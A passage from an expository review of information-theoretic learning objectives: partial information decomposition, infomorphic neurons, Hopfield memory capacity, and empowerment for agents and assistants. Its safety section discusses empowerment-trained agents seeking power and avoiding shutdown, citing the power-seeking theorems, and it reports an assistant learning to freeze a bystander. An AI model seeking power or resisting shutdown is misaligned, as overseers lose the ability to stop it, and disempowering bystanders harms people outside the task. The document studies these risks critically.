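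where I(Y;D|C) is the information that the output gives about the driving input to someone who already knows the context, and φ is a constant from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The part in square brackets is the information that knowing the context makes superfluous. If D and C are copies of one fair bit and Y is a third copy, the bracket comes to 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

The bracket can also be negative. Let D and C be independent fair bits, and let the output Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Y alone gives no information about D, but it gives a full bit once C is known, so the bracket is 0 − 1 = −1. If an output contained one bit of each kind, the bracket would be zero, as it would be for pure noise.

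Coherent infomax helps a neuron select relevant information, but it doesn't stop neurons from duplicating each other. Two neurons with the same driving input and context will detect the same agreement between input and context.

### Partial information decomposition

In 2010 Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed a way to separate the two effects that cancel in the bracket. Partial information decomposition divides the information that several inputs give about an output into parts. With two inputs there are four:

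- **redundant** information (R), which either input provides on its own
- **unique** information from the driving input (U_D)
- **unique** information from the context (U_C)
- **synergistic** information (S), which only the two inputs together provide

The copied bit is the standard example of redundancy, and exclusive-or is the standard example of synergy. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) compare synergy to an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it, neither of which is useful without the other.

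Shannon's theory supplies three equations for these parts:

I(Y;D) = R + U_D

I(Y;C) = R + U_C

I(Y;D,C) = R + U_D + U_C + S

There are three equations and four unknowns, so the equations don't settle the answer. In the two standard examples, requiring that no part be negative is enough to settle it. For the copied bit, all three totals are 1, and the only solution without negative parts has R = 1 and the rest zero. For exclusive-or, the totals are 0, 0 and 1, which forces S = 1.

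In most cases, the equations don't determine the four parts. For example, if the output is the logical AND of two independent fair bits, so that it is 1 only when both are 1, each input alone gives 0.311 bits of information about the output, and together they give 0.811. Any redundancy from 0 to 0.311 bits satisfies the equations with no negative parts. Someone therefore has to supply an extra definition, usually of redundancy, and the other three parts then follow by subtraction.

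The networks described below use a definition that Abdullah Makkeh, Aaron Gutknecht and Michael Wibral published in 2021. Imagine two observers, one who sees only D and one who sees only C. If D has the value d and C has the value c, both observers know at least that "D is d or C is c". Redundancy is the average effect of this shared knowledge on the probability of the actual output:

R = average of log₂ [ P(y | d or c) / P(y) ]

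For the copied bit, the shared knowledge determines the output, so R is 1 bit. For the AND, R is about 0.12 bits, while several other definitions give the full 0.311. This definition is useful in practice because R changes smoothly with the probabilities, so a network can follow its gradient.

Wibral and his co-authors used the decomposition to compare older goals. Coherent infomax becomes

R + φ U_D − (1 − φ) S

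so it penalises synergy, which nobody had listed among its aims. Wibral and colleagues argue that the penalty suits those aims, because a synergistic output would mix the context into the message. It also means that such a neuron can't easily learn the exclusive-or of its driving input and its context. Infomax, applied to the driving input, becomes R + U_D. Shared and unique information count equally, so if the context carries the neighbours' activity, a neuron gains as much by repeating its neighbours as by adding something new.

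### Neurons with an adjustable goal

The obvious next step is to let the designer set the weight of each part. Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2023), in *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning*, built what they call infomorphic neurons, each of which maximises

G = γ₁U_D + γ₂U_C + γ₃R + γ₄S + γ₅H(Y|D,C)

The last term is the neuron's own randomness. The γ's are the goal weights, which the designer fixes before training, unlike the connection weights, which the neuron learns.

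An infomorphic neuron adds up its driving inputs to get a number r and its contextual inputs to get a number c. It then outputs +1 or −1 at random, with a probability that depends on both. In two of the experiments, the probability was calculated from r(0.5 + σ(2rc)), where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The part in brackets always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the context can strengthen or weaken the response to the driving inputs but never reverse it.

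Ten of these neurons learned to classify MNIST digits. Each received the whole image as its driving input and, as context, a signal indicating whether the image showed its assigned digit. The goal gave redundancy a weight of 1, so that neurons would extract the information the image and label share. It gave each of the other three information parts a weight of 0.1, which kept neurons from falling silent. Accuracy averaged 89.7%, against 91.9% for logistic regression. Without labels at test time, the network has the same form as logistic regression, so its accuracy is close to the best it could reach.

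Another experiment used no labels. Eight neurons received images of eight horizontal bars, each present half the time, and each neuron also received the output of the other seven as context. Each neuron's only goal was to encode information about the image that the other seven did not. Almost every neuron learned a different bar, and the layer carried nearly all 8 bits of information in the image. Occasionally, two neurons learned the same bar. To make this rarer, the researchers shrank the weights strongly during the first half of training, which prolonged the competition between neurons.

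Each experiment solved half of the problem. Redundancy with a label selects relevant information, but the ten digit neurons would have repeated one another if the designers hadn't given each a different digit. Uniqueness prevents repetition but doesn't select for relevance. A neuron in the middle of a larger network needs information that is both relevant and not repeated by other neurons, so it needs a third input.

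### Three inputs and nineteen goal weights

Schneider and colleagues gave each hidden neuron three inputs: a feedforward input from the image, a context input from the label and a lateral input from other neurons in the same layer. With three inputs, the decomposition has 18 parts, because information can also be available, for instance, both from the first input alone and from the other two combined. Shannon's theory gives only seven equations for these 18 parts. The neuron's goal has 19 weights, one for each part and one for the neuron's randomness. A fourth input would raise the number of parts to 166.

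One part is the information that the image and the label both provide but the other neurons don't. This part corresponds directly to the combined aim, and it is the only part that the goal the researchers worked out by hand maximises.

Training goes as follows:

1. The network processes a batch of 1,024 images with their labels. The hidden layer runs twice on each image, and the outputs of the first run become the lateral inputs of the second.
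2. For each neuron, the algorithm sorts the feedforward, context and lateral sums into 20 bins each and counts how often every combination occurs.
3. The neuron's activation function gives its probability of firing for each combination. Multiplying this by the counts gives the joint distribution of inputs and output.
4. The algorithm applies the shared-knowledge formula to each of 18 groupings of the inputs, then solves a fixed set of linear equations to obtain the 18 parts.
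5. It multiplies every part, and the randomness, by the matching goal weight and adds up the results to get G.
6. It calculates the gradient of G for that neuron's connection weights alone and moves them a small step uphill.

No error signal passes from one neuron to another, but the rule is far more elaborate than Oja's. There are 8,000 possible combinations of bins, so a batch of 1,024 images leaves most of them empty. The gradient calculation also holds the counts from step 2 fixed, although they depend on the weights being updated. Schneider's group say they have no strong theoretical argument for this and justify it by its results. Makkeh and colleagues concede that real neurons are unlikely to compute anything so complicated, though simpler rules might approximate it.

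### How well the networks classify

A network with 100 hidden neurons reached 92.8% accuracy on MNIST using the goal the researchers had worked out by hand. They then searched for better goal weights by computer, and the best set reached 94.9%, about the same as a network of that size trained by backpropagation.

When every neuron received lateral input from every other, accuracy peaked at 500 neurons and fell in larger layers, apparently because so many interacting neurons never settled. Limiting each neuron to 100 lateral connections fixed this. At 2,000 neurons the network reached 97.5%, compared with 98.0% for backpropagation. In preliminary tests, a network with hidden layers of 1,600 and 400 neurons reached 97.7% with the same goal weights.

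On CIFAR-10, a network with 100 hidden neurons scored 42.5% after a new search, compared with 42.2% for backpropagation. Both scores are poor, since the system that Fatan Serj and colleagues trained with local rules reached 80.1% on the same images. The near-tie indicates that the single small layer, rather than the learning rule, limited both networks. How the method would perform in a network large enough for the task is still unknown.

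To find out which goal weights mattered on MNIST, Schneider and co-workers set them to zero one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. Four turned out to be critical:

| Part of the output's information | Goal weight |
|---|---|
| In the image and the label, but not in other neurons | 0.98 |
| In the image and other neurons, but not in the label | −0.99 |
| In the image, the label and other neurons | 0.33 |
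| Available only by combining the image with the label, and also by combining it with other neurons | −0.97 |

The first row agrees with the hand-reasoned goal, and the second complements it. The third is more surprising because it slightly rewards neurons for repeating one another, provided that what they repeat is relevant. On CIFAR-10, the weights in the first and third rows mattered most, and the researchers interpret them as favouring redundancy over uniqueness. This may be because these neurons fire at random and, as in Linsker's trade-off, copies help when signals are noisy.

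### Memory as agreement

The same approach has worked well on a quite different problem, storing patterns in a Hopfield network. The neurons in this network all connect to one another, and each stored pattern is a stable state. If the network starts near a stored pattern, it should settle into that pattern. The original version sets its weights by a Hebbian rule and can store about 0.14 patterns per neuron, or 14 patterns in a network of 100 neurons.

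Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*, first examined a Hebbian network of 500 neurons. They compared each neuron's input from the other neurons with its target, the value it should take in the stored pattern. Below the network's capacity, most of the information in a neuron's output was redundant, meaning that either the input or the target alone provided it. Above capacity, redundancy fell and the network failed to recall the patterns.

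They then trained networks of 100 neurons to maximise redundancy directly, and compared this with other goals.

| What each neuron maximises | Patterns stored per neuron |
|---|---|
| Information about its input from other neurons | none |
| Redundancy minus synergy | none |
| Information about that input and the target together | 0.85 |
| Redundancy | 1.59 |
| Information about the target | 1.62 |
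| The two best goals from a search | 1.68 and 1.70 |

The theoretical limit on capacity for uncorrelated patterns is 2. The first row shows a neuron that simply maximises the information it passes on, and it stores no patterns. The second shows the original form of coherent infomax, with φ at zero. Maximising redundancy gives a far higher capacity than either, but so does maximising plain mutual information with the target, which needs no decomposition. Blümel and colleagues argue that the plain measure works because it raises redundancy as a side effect. They found that recall fails once redundancy falls, even though the mutual information stays high. Redundancy therefore explains the result better, but an engineer who only wanted the capacity could maximise mutual information instead.

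The capacity figures come from a test that starts the network in the exact pattern and checks that it stays there. A useful memory must also recover a pattern from a damaged copy, and above about 0.8 patterns per neuron, every method tested had almost no tolerance for damage. The best goals more than double the number of patterns a network can hold beyond that point, but not the number it can recall from a damaged copy.

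### The task objective one level up

Each infomorphic neuron has its own goal, and no formula in the network includes accuracy, but the task still guides learning. The classifiers use the correct label as context, and each neuron in the memories receives its correct value as a teaching signal. Schneider's group also tried replacing the hidden layer's labels with feedback from the output layer. This performed worse with 100 neurons but worked well in large layers. The output neurons still received labels during training, so the labels influenced the hidden layer indirectly.

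The goal weights were also chosen using the task. The researchers ran six searches of 1,000 trials each on MNIST. Each trial trained a network with one set of goal weights and scored it by its accuracy on labelled validation images, and the search used the scores to propose the next set. From the six winning sets, the researchers kept the one that did best in larger layers. Accuracy is normally the designer's test for such a network, but here an outer process maximised it, as in the search for symbolic learning rules by Perin and colleagues. The task objective had moved from the neurons to the procedure that chose their goals.

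On MNIST, the search improved accuracy by 2.1 percentage points over a goal that people had worked out by reasoning. The nineteen weights it found can't hold much detail about digits, compared with the hidden layer's 78,400 connections to the pixels. Nor were they specific to MNIST. When used unchanged on CIFAR-10, they gave 41.1% accuracy, only 1.4 points below the weights from a dedicated search. The weights seem to describe classification in general, so most of the information about the particular task must have come through the labels.

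The bars experiment is the best case for doing without a task objective, since it used neither labels nor a search. But its designers knew that the images contained eight independent bars, and they gave the network eight neurons and a goal that rewards independence. Nobody knows in advance how many parts natural images contain, and designers would need a way to tell whether a given set of goal weights was working.

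Schneider and co-workers present the search as a way to discover what a task requires of each neuron, in terms a person can read. This is an advantage over searching for a formula with no obvious meaning, but the answer may not be unique. The two best goals for Hopfield memory store almost the same number of patterns, yet their weights for unique information from the target are −0.27 and 0.48, and their weights for synergy are −0.77 and 0.04. Someone who had run only one of the searches might have drawn a confident conclusion about whether memory requires neurons to avoid synergy.

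### The dispute over the parts

Interpreting the goal weights also depends on whether the parts of the decomposition mean what their names suggest. Liardi's review counts at least 19 approaches to it and finds no consensus, partly because no approach can satisfy every reasonable requirement at once.

*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a partial information decomposition can have any two of the following three properties of ordinary mutual information, but not all three. The first is that no part is negative. The second is that relabelling a variable's values, or listing a pair of variables in a different order, changes nothing. The third is a chain rule, under which redundancy about a pair of variables equals redundancy about the first plus redundancy about the second once the first is known.

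The proof takes two independent fair bits, A and B, as inputs. The output is the pair (A, X), where X is the exclusive-or of A and B.

- **A first.** B gives no information about A, so the inputs share none. Once A is known, the input A has nothing to add about X, so again they share none. The redundancy is 0.
- **X first.** Neither input alone gives any information about X, so they share none. Once X is known, each input is enough to work out A, so they share the whole bit. The redundancy is 1.

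The pair is the same in both calculations, and only the order has changed.

Every definition therefore involves a trade-off, and the choice of definition affects the numbers even in very small examples. The table compares Williams and Beer's original definition, a widely used one from Nils Bertschinger's group, and the shared-knowledge definition that infomorphic networks use. In every row, the inputs are fair bits.

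| Output | Williams and Beer | Bertschinger | Shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a bit that both inputs carry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND of independent bits | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Both of two independent bits | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Exclusive-or of independent bits | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |

Much of the argument began with the third row, where two independent inputs each supply a different half of the output. Critics of the original definition objected that such inputs should share nothing. In the last row, the shared-knowledge definition gives a negative redundancy. Suppose both inputs are 0, so the output is 0. The only thing both observers know is that at least one input is 0. That leaves three equally likely cases, and the output is 0 in only one of them, so their shared knowledge lowers the probability of the true output from 1/2 to 1/3. Defenders of this definition therefore interpret negative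 redundancy as misinformation.

The interpretation is coherent, but a goal of maximising unique information can score a neuron equally for passing on its input and for scrambling it. Suppose the driving input and the context are independent fair bits. If the neuron outputs their exclusive-or, neither input alone gives any information about the output, yet each is assigned 0.58 bits of "unique" information because the parts must still add up. If the neuron simply copies the driving input, its unique information from that input is also 0.58 bits. Makkeh's neurons can't scramble the input in this way because their activation function doesn't let the context reverse a response. As with infomax, some of what the goal appears to achieve is due to a constraint that the designers chose.

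Matthias and colleagues, two of whom helped develop infomorphic networks, reply that the networks learn, so the quantities can guide learning even if people dispute whether they measure redundancy or synergy. This is a sound defence of the learning rule, since gradient ascent needs only a number that rises when the network improves. It is less helpful for interpreting a goal weight of 0.98 as a description of what a neuron does, and such interpretations were the main reason for preferring these goals to backpropagation. Repeating an analysis with several definitions is a better defence of those interpretations. Blümel's group did this for the Hebbian memory, and the link between redundancy and successful recall held under the other definitions they tried.

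## Influence over the environment as a figure of merit

SAILnet's neurons could not affect the next photograph they received. An agent is a system whose outputs are actions, which affect what it observes next. A designer can therefore score an agent by how much difference its actions make.

Infomax rewards a layer for the information that flows from its input to its output. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed measuring the flow in the other direction, from an agent's actions, through the world, to its own sensors, and named this measure empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because they value being prepared. Empowerment is an attempt to measure this preparedness without specifying a task.

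### Empowerment as a channel capacity

Suppose an agent in state s takes an action A and then observes S′. Its empowerment is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

The formula treats the world as a noisy channel, where the actions are the signals sent and the observation is the signal received. p(a) is how often the agent uses each action, and the maximum over p(a) is the channel's capacity, the most information it could carry. Empowerment therefore depends on the state, the world and the available actions, but not on which of those actions the agent takes. An agent that always turns left has the same empowerment as one in the same place that moves at random.

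If every action has a single certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes that the agent can produce and sense. For example, suppose an agent on a 3 by 3 grid can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. From the centre, the four moves lead to four different cells, so the empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit walls and leave the agent in place, so there are only three outcomes and the empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. An agent that used all four moves equally often in the corner would stay put half the time and send only 1.5 bits. To reach 1.58, it has to make the three outcomes equally likely.

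The middle of an edge also scores 2 bits, since bumping into the wall counts as a fourth outcome. Looking more than one step ahead distinguishes it from the centre. In n-step empowerment, A is a sequence of n actions and S′ is the observation after the last action.

| Steps | Centre | Middle of an edge | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 bits | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 2.81 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

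With four steps, the agent can reach all nine cells from anywhere, so every position has the same score and the agent has no reason to prefer one. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Somebody has to choose a horizon long enough to be informative but short enough that positions still differ in score.

The choice of sensors matters just as much. In one of Klyubin's examples, an agent shares a grid with a box that it can push. If the agent senses only its own position, the box doesn't affect its empowerment. If it also senses the box, its empowerment is highest near the box, because two routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places. A box that the agent can't push lowers the empowerment of the cells around it.

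Noise reduces empowerment just as it reduces the capacity of any channel. If an agent has two moves and the world swaps them 10% of the time, the agent has 0.53 bits of empowerment, as in the earlier example of a channel that flips its signals. A screen of random dots that the agent can't affect adds no empowerment.

In a maze of 10 by 10 cells, where the agent could also stand still, Klyubin's group found that five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to 11 to 46 reachable cells. Cells with high scores also tended to be closer, on average, to the rest of the maze, so the local calculation reflected a global property even though most of the maze lay beyond the five-step horizon. Salge and colleagues caution that nobody knows in general when this happens, and it can't happen if something important lies just out of range. They also point out that an agent maximising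 empowerment won't seek a state that people want it to reach if that state offers few options. Kiefer (2025) explains in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that empowerment is closely related mathematically to free energy, a bound on how surprising an agent's observations are.

### Guessing the action from its result

Exact calculation soon becomes impossible. Four moves over ten steps give more than a million sequences, and noise gives each sequence many outcomes. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a practical substitute. The information between action and result can also be written as

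I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

This is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the result, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The designer trains a second network, an inverse model q, to guess the action from the states before and after it. The agent then receives

reward = log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)

where π is the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

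In the centre of the grid, with all four moves equally likely, the second term contributes 2 bits. If the model gives the right move a probability of 100%, the first term is zero and the reward is 2 bits. At 80%, the reward is 1.68 bits. In the corner, even a perfect model can't determine which wall the agent bumped into, so the reward is 1 bit for a bump and 2 bits for a successful move. The average reward there is 1.5 bits, exactly the information that this policy sends.

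On average, the reward can't exceed the information sent under the current policy, which can't exceed the empowerment. A poor model therefore underestimates the agent's influence. The inverse model is also easier to learn than a model of the next observation, because it has to choose among a few actions instead of predicting a whole picture.

But a bound on one-step influence can miss influence that takes longer to appear. In one of Belikov's examples, the agent takes two actions, each 0 or 1, and then observes their exclusive-or. The information is purely synergistic, so the one-step rewards add up to zero, while two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

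InfoNCE, when adapted to measure influence, can also give a high estimate for an agent that has none. In a strategy game, the frame a few seconds from now looks much like the present one. If the critic has to pick it out from frames taken from all over the game, it can succeed without any information about what the agent did. Belikov recommends comparing the real outcome only with outcomes that other actions could have produced from the same state, which a learned model of the world can simulate.

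### Curiosity, learning progress and skills

Empowerment gives an agent no direct reason to explore. An agent that has found a place with many options can stay there and learn nothing about the rest of the world. Other intrinsic rewards, which also depend only on what the agent observes, encourage exploration more directly.

Curiosity, in its simplest form, is a reward for prediction error. A model predicts the next observation, and the agent earns more when the prediction is further off. This draws the agent towards unfamiliar things until the model has learned them. Learning progress instead rewards the fall in the error when the model updates. Jürgen Schmidhuber developed the theory behind both. Suppose an agent can look at a blank wall, watch a screen of random noise or pull a lever whose effects follow a rule it can learn:

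| | Error before update | Error after update | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Lever, while learning | 8 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Lever, once learned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error will watch the noise forever. A common remedy is to predict only the features of the observation that help an inverse model guess the agent's actions, which excludes noise the agent can't affect. An agent rewarded for learning progress avoids the noise without this remedy. But its reward also disappears once it has mastered the lever, so it has no reason to use what it has learned. It also earns no reward for a lever that is too difficult for its model to make any progress on.

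A related reward, information gain, measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the state of the world. Pure noise doesn't change these beliefs, so it gives no reward. But an agent could collect reward forever by throwing a fair die and looking at the result, which resolves log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of uncertainty each time.

Skill discovery rewards an agent for behaving in several distinguishable ways. In the best-known version, which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2018, the program draws a skill number z at the start of each episode and gives it to the agent. A second network φ then predicts z from the states that the agent visits, and the reward is log₂ φ(z | s) − log₂ p(z). With four equally likely skills, a perfect prediction gives a reward of 2 bits. But an agent in the middle of a large disc can get the full reward by taking one step north, south, east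 or west, depending on z, without exploring the rest of the disc. A robot can get it by waving its arms in four different patterns. The reward also discourages skills that reach the same state by different routes, and it provides no way to combine skills to reach a goal.

Empowerment fails when many states are easy to reach. If the agent in the grid finds a switch with 16 settings, each one action away, the switch gives it 4 bits, twice what it gets from walking, so it does best to stay and flip the switch. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it to addictive video games. Two agents can also get stuck on each other in this way. If one always repeats the other's messages, the sender fully controls what it observes next. With 1,000 possible messages, it gains almost 10 bits per exchange, even if the messages aren't about anything.

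Belikov doubts that any change to the agent can solve this problem, and suggests that animals escape it because their resources run out. He proposes testing this in a simulated world where every action uses energy and a tired agent moves weakly and unpredictably. Low energy would then reduce empowerment, so the agent would have to leave its toy and look for food, although eating earns no reward. The experiment remains a proposal. If it works, the designer will have replaced a reward for eating with a world in which eating restores empowerment, much as Linsker used a noise model to make position matter but not outline.

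Intrinsic rewards help when a task's own reward is rare. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) trained agents in small grid worlds that gave no reward until the agent finished the task. They added either an estimate of empowerment or a curiosity reward for observations that a compressing network reproduced badly. In a world of three rooms, agents with neither addition needed an average of 6.7 million steps to master the task, compared with 670,000 with the empowerment reward and 330,000 with curiosity. In a corridor with a locked door, agents with the empowerment reward were fastest, at 210,000 steps, compared with 250,000 with neither addition and 280,000 with curiosity. The better reward depended on the task, and Massari and colleagues also tuned the networks by hand for each world.

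### Several agents at once

When agents share a world, one agent's actions can interfere with another's influence over it. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, account for this by treating each agent's actions as the signal in its own channel and the other agents' actions as interference. Their method adjusts each agent's signals in turn until none can gain by changing its own.

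The researchers first joined the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each agent could turn only its own hinge and sensed only its own angle. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one down through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could stay upright together, but each generally had less empowerment than the dominant agent in an unequal pair. The researchers also had one agent maximise the other's empowerment instead of its own. With this help, the other agent could stand upright in many cases where it was too weak to do so alone.

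The second test used a simulated flock of 125 agents, which the standard flocking rules steer towards a common heading. As the flock lines up, each agent loses control over its own direction, and average empowerment falls. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In another run with 100 agents, all but one maximised the empowerment of a single leader. They lined up with one another, and the leader went the opposite way. Shah and colleagues wrote no rule for domination, cooperation or opposing streams. The outcome depended on the agents' relative strength, how they were connected and whose empowerment each one maximised.

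### The safety objection

The stronger pendulum illustrates the main objection to empowerment as a training objective. An agent rewarded for its own influence is rewarded for gaining power, even when other agents lose by it. The objection also applies to shutdown, because an agent that is off can produce only one outcome and so has zero bits of empowerment. Salge and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives an agent a natural drive to avoid death, but the same drive is a hazard in a machine that people may need to turn off.

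Researchers in AI safety have long worried that agents with quite ordinary goals would seek power too, because power is useful for almost anything. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave it a mathematical form. They model the world as a finite set of states, with a reward R(s) for being in each, and define an agent's power in state s as

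POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. POWER averages over many possible reward functions, so it measures how well the agent could do at a wide range of goals.

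Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent collects the same reward forever, and POWER is ½. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, it gets the better of two random rewards, and POWER is ⅔. With n such choices, POWER is n/(n + 1).

The theorems then compare how many reward functions make each choice best. Suppose an agent can enter shutdown or go to any of three other states, and can stay in whichever it reaches. The four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will settle in the state worth 4. Shutdown is worth 4 in 6 of the 24 possible assignments of rewards, so avoiding shutdown is best in the other 18.

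Turner and colleagues proved that in any such situation, for any given set of rewards, at least half the ways of assigning them to the states make avoiding shutdown optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the guarantee to three-quarters in an example with four such states, which matches the count above. They suggest that in Pac-Man, which has thousands of possible end states, perhaps one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

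These results rest on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy. Trained networks rarely do.
- The options on one side of a choice include a matching copy of those on the other. The result about shutdown also assumes an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward.
- "Most" means most of the shuffled versions of a reward function, with each version counting equally. Designers don't shuffle rewards at random.

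Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits but expect the main conclusions to hold in more realistic cases. An agent that seeks POWER by keeping its options open doesn't necessarily take POWER away from others, and the researchers say they can't yet explain formally when it does.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems don't establish what the case for catastrophe requires. Even if power would help with an agent's goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue it, and the claim that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is much stronger still. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

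This is a good reply to anyone who treats the theorems as a forecast, but it is less reassuring about an agent trained on empowerment alone. Influence is that agent's whole training objective, with no concern for fairness or law to set against it. The danger depends on the agent's horizon and sensors. An agent that looks three steps ahead and has a switch with 16 settings will probably do no more than change the settings. The risk grows as designers extend the horizon and add sensors, which they also have to do to make the agent useful.

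### Maximising a person's influence

In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed instead rewarding an assistant for increasing someone else's empowerment, or what that person can do. Assistants usually infer a person's goal and help with it, but help with the wrong goal can be worse than none. Clearing away the boxes around a trapped person, for example, helps wherever that person was going. To reduce the computation needed, Du's group simulated random moves by the person and measured how widely the end points were spread.

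In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues replaced this with a learned estimate, similar to InfoNCE, and applied it to a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Both methods approximate effective empowerment, which is the information that a person's actions carry under their actual policy, without maximising over p(a). Someone who has settled firmly on one course of action has no effective empowerment, even if many other options are open, so an assistant might raise the score just by making that person less decided.

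Researchers applied empowerment to language models in 2025. Evan Ellis, Myers and colleagues trained a coding assistant to write the predictable stretches of code and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make, so that each thing the programmer types has more effect on the finished program. In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner instead used empowerment as a measurement, estimating the influence of language-model agents from records of their actions.

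### A third person in the room

Earlier work on assistance mostly considered one assistant and one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander, someone the assistant affects but doesn't serve. Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, consists of small grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, which reappears elsewhere when they reach it. Both are simulated and follow fixed route-planning programs, so only the assistant learns.

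The bystander's loss is

loss = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps counting slightly less. The reference assistant acts at random. Whenever the loss is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts of 5 by 5 cells for each of four levels of capability. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost.

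| What the assistant can do | Maximise user's empowerment | Infer user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some of the harm came from clumsiness. Assistants that could push boxes but not pull them back sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Assistants also harmed bystanders through neglect. When a bystander started out trapped in a corner where the user's goal never appeared, the assistant learned to leave it there.

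The bottom row has the widest gap. The assistant that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user, probably because the bystander got in the way. The assistant that maximised empowerment had little reason to do this, because its estimate of the user's empowerment assumed that the bystander moved at random, and freezing the real one would not raise that estimate. This simplification seems to have protected the bystander, and a more accurate estimate might have removed that protection.

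More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. An assistant that could move any box had more ways to help the user than one that could move only the boxes beside it, and it harmed the bystander less often under the empowerment objective. The choice of objective made a large difference to the two more capable assistants but no significant difference to the other two.

The percentages count any loss to the bystander, however small, so an assistant that helped the bystander as often as it hurt would score about 50%. Only the 96% is far above that level, and the two lowest figures are well below it. Losses are measured against a random assistant, which in the bottom row presumably freezes the bystander now and then, making the trained assistant look less harmful. The layouts aren't typical of grids in general, because the generator searched for places where boxes could hem in the user. The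 study's best evidence is the contrast between 27% and 96%, but it can't show how often real assistants harm bystanders.

### Whose influence counts

The simplest remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's and maximise the total. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment alone had disempowered the bystander. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 and didn't change significantly in the rest. The bystander also reached its goals more often, but the user reached its own less often.

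That drawback results from equal weights, and neither information theory nor the experiment can show whether equal weights are right. A plain total also ignores how influence is distributed. If one person has 7 bits and another has 1, the total is the same as if each had 4. Every extra bystander also makes the calculation harder, because the assistant has to know what actions each of them could take.

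In 2025, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed a measure that directly accounts for how power is distributed among people. It is based on how well each person could achieve a wide range of possible goals, allowing for limited rationality and social norms. It then combines people's power over the long term in a way that penalises inequality and risk, so two people with power of 4 each would score better than two with 7 and 1. They have the agent maximise this score only softly, favouring better actions without always taking the best one. This is partly a precaution in case the measure is wrong.

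An assistant using such a measure doesn't need to be rewarded for its own influence or to guess what any one person wants. But its designers must decide who counts as affected, which goals to include and how heavily to penalise inequality. In Disempower-Grid, leaving one person out of the objective was enough for an assistant to learn to freeze them.

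## Staying in viable or expected states as a figure of merit

A designer can score a machine by whether certain quantities stay within bounds. This differs from maximising empowerment, where more is always better. Animals stay alive by keeping such quantities in range. Their blood sugar can be too high or too low, and a body temperature in the healthy range needs no improvement. On a small scale, each neuron in SAILnet also regulates a quantity this way, adjusting its threshold to keep its firing rate near a preset value.

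### A machine that rewires itself

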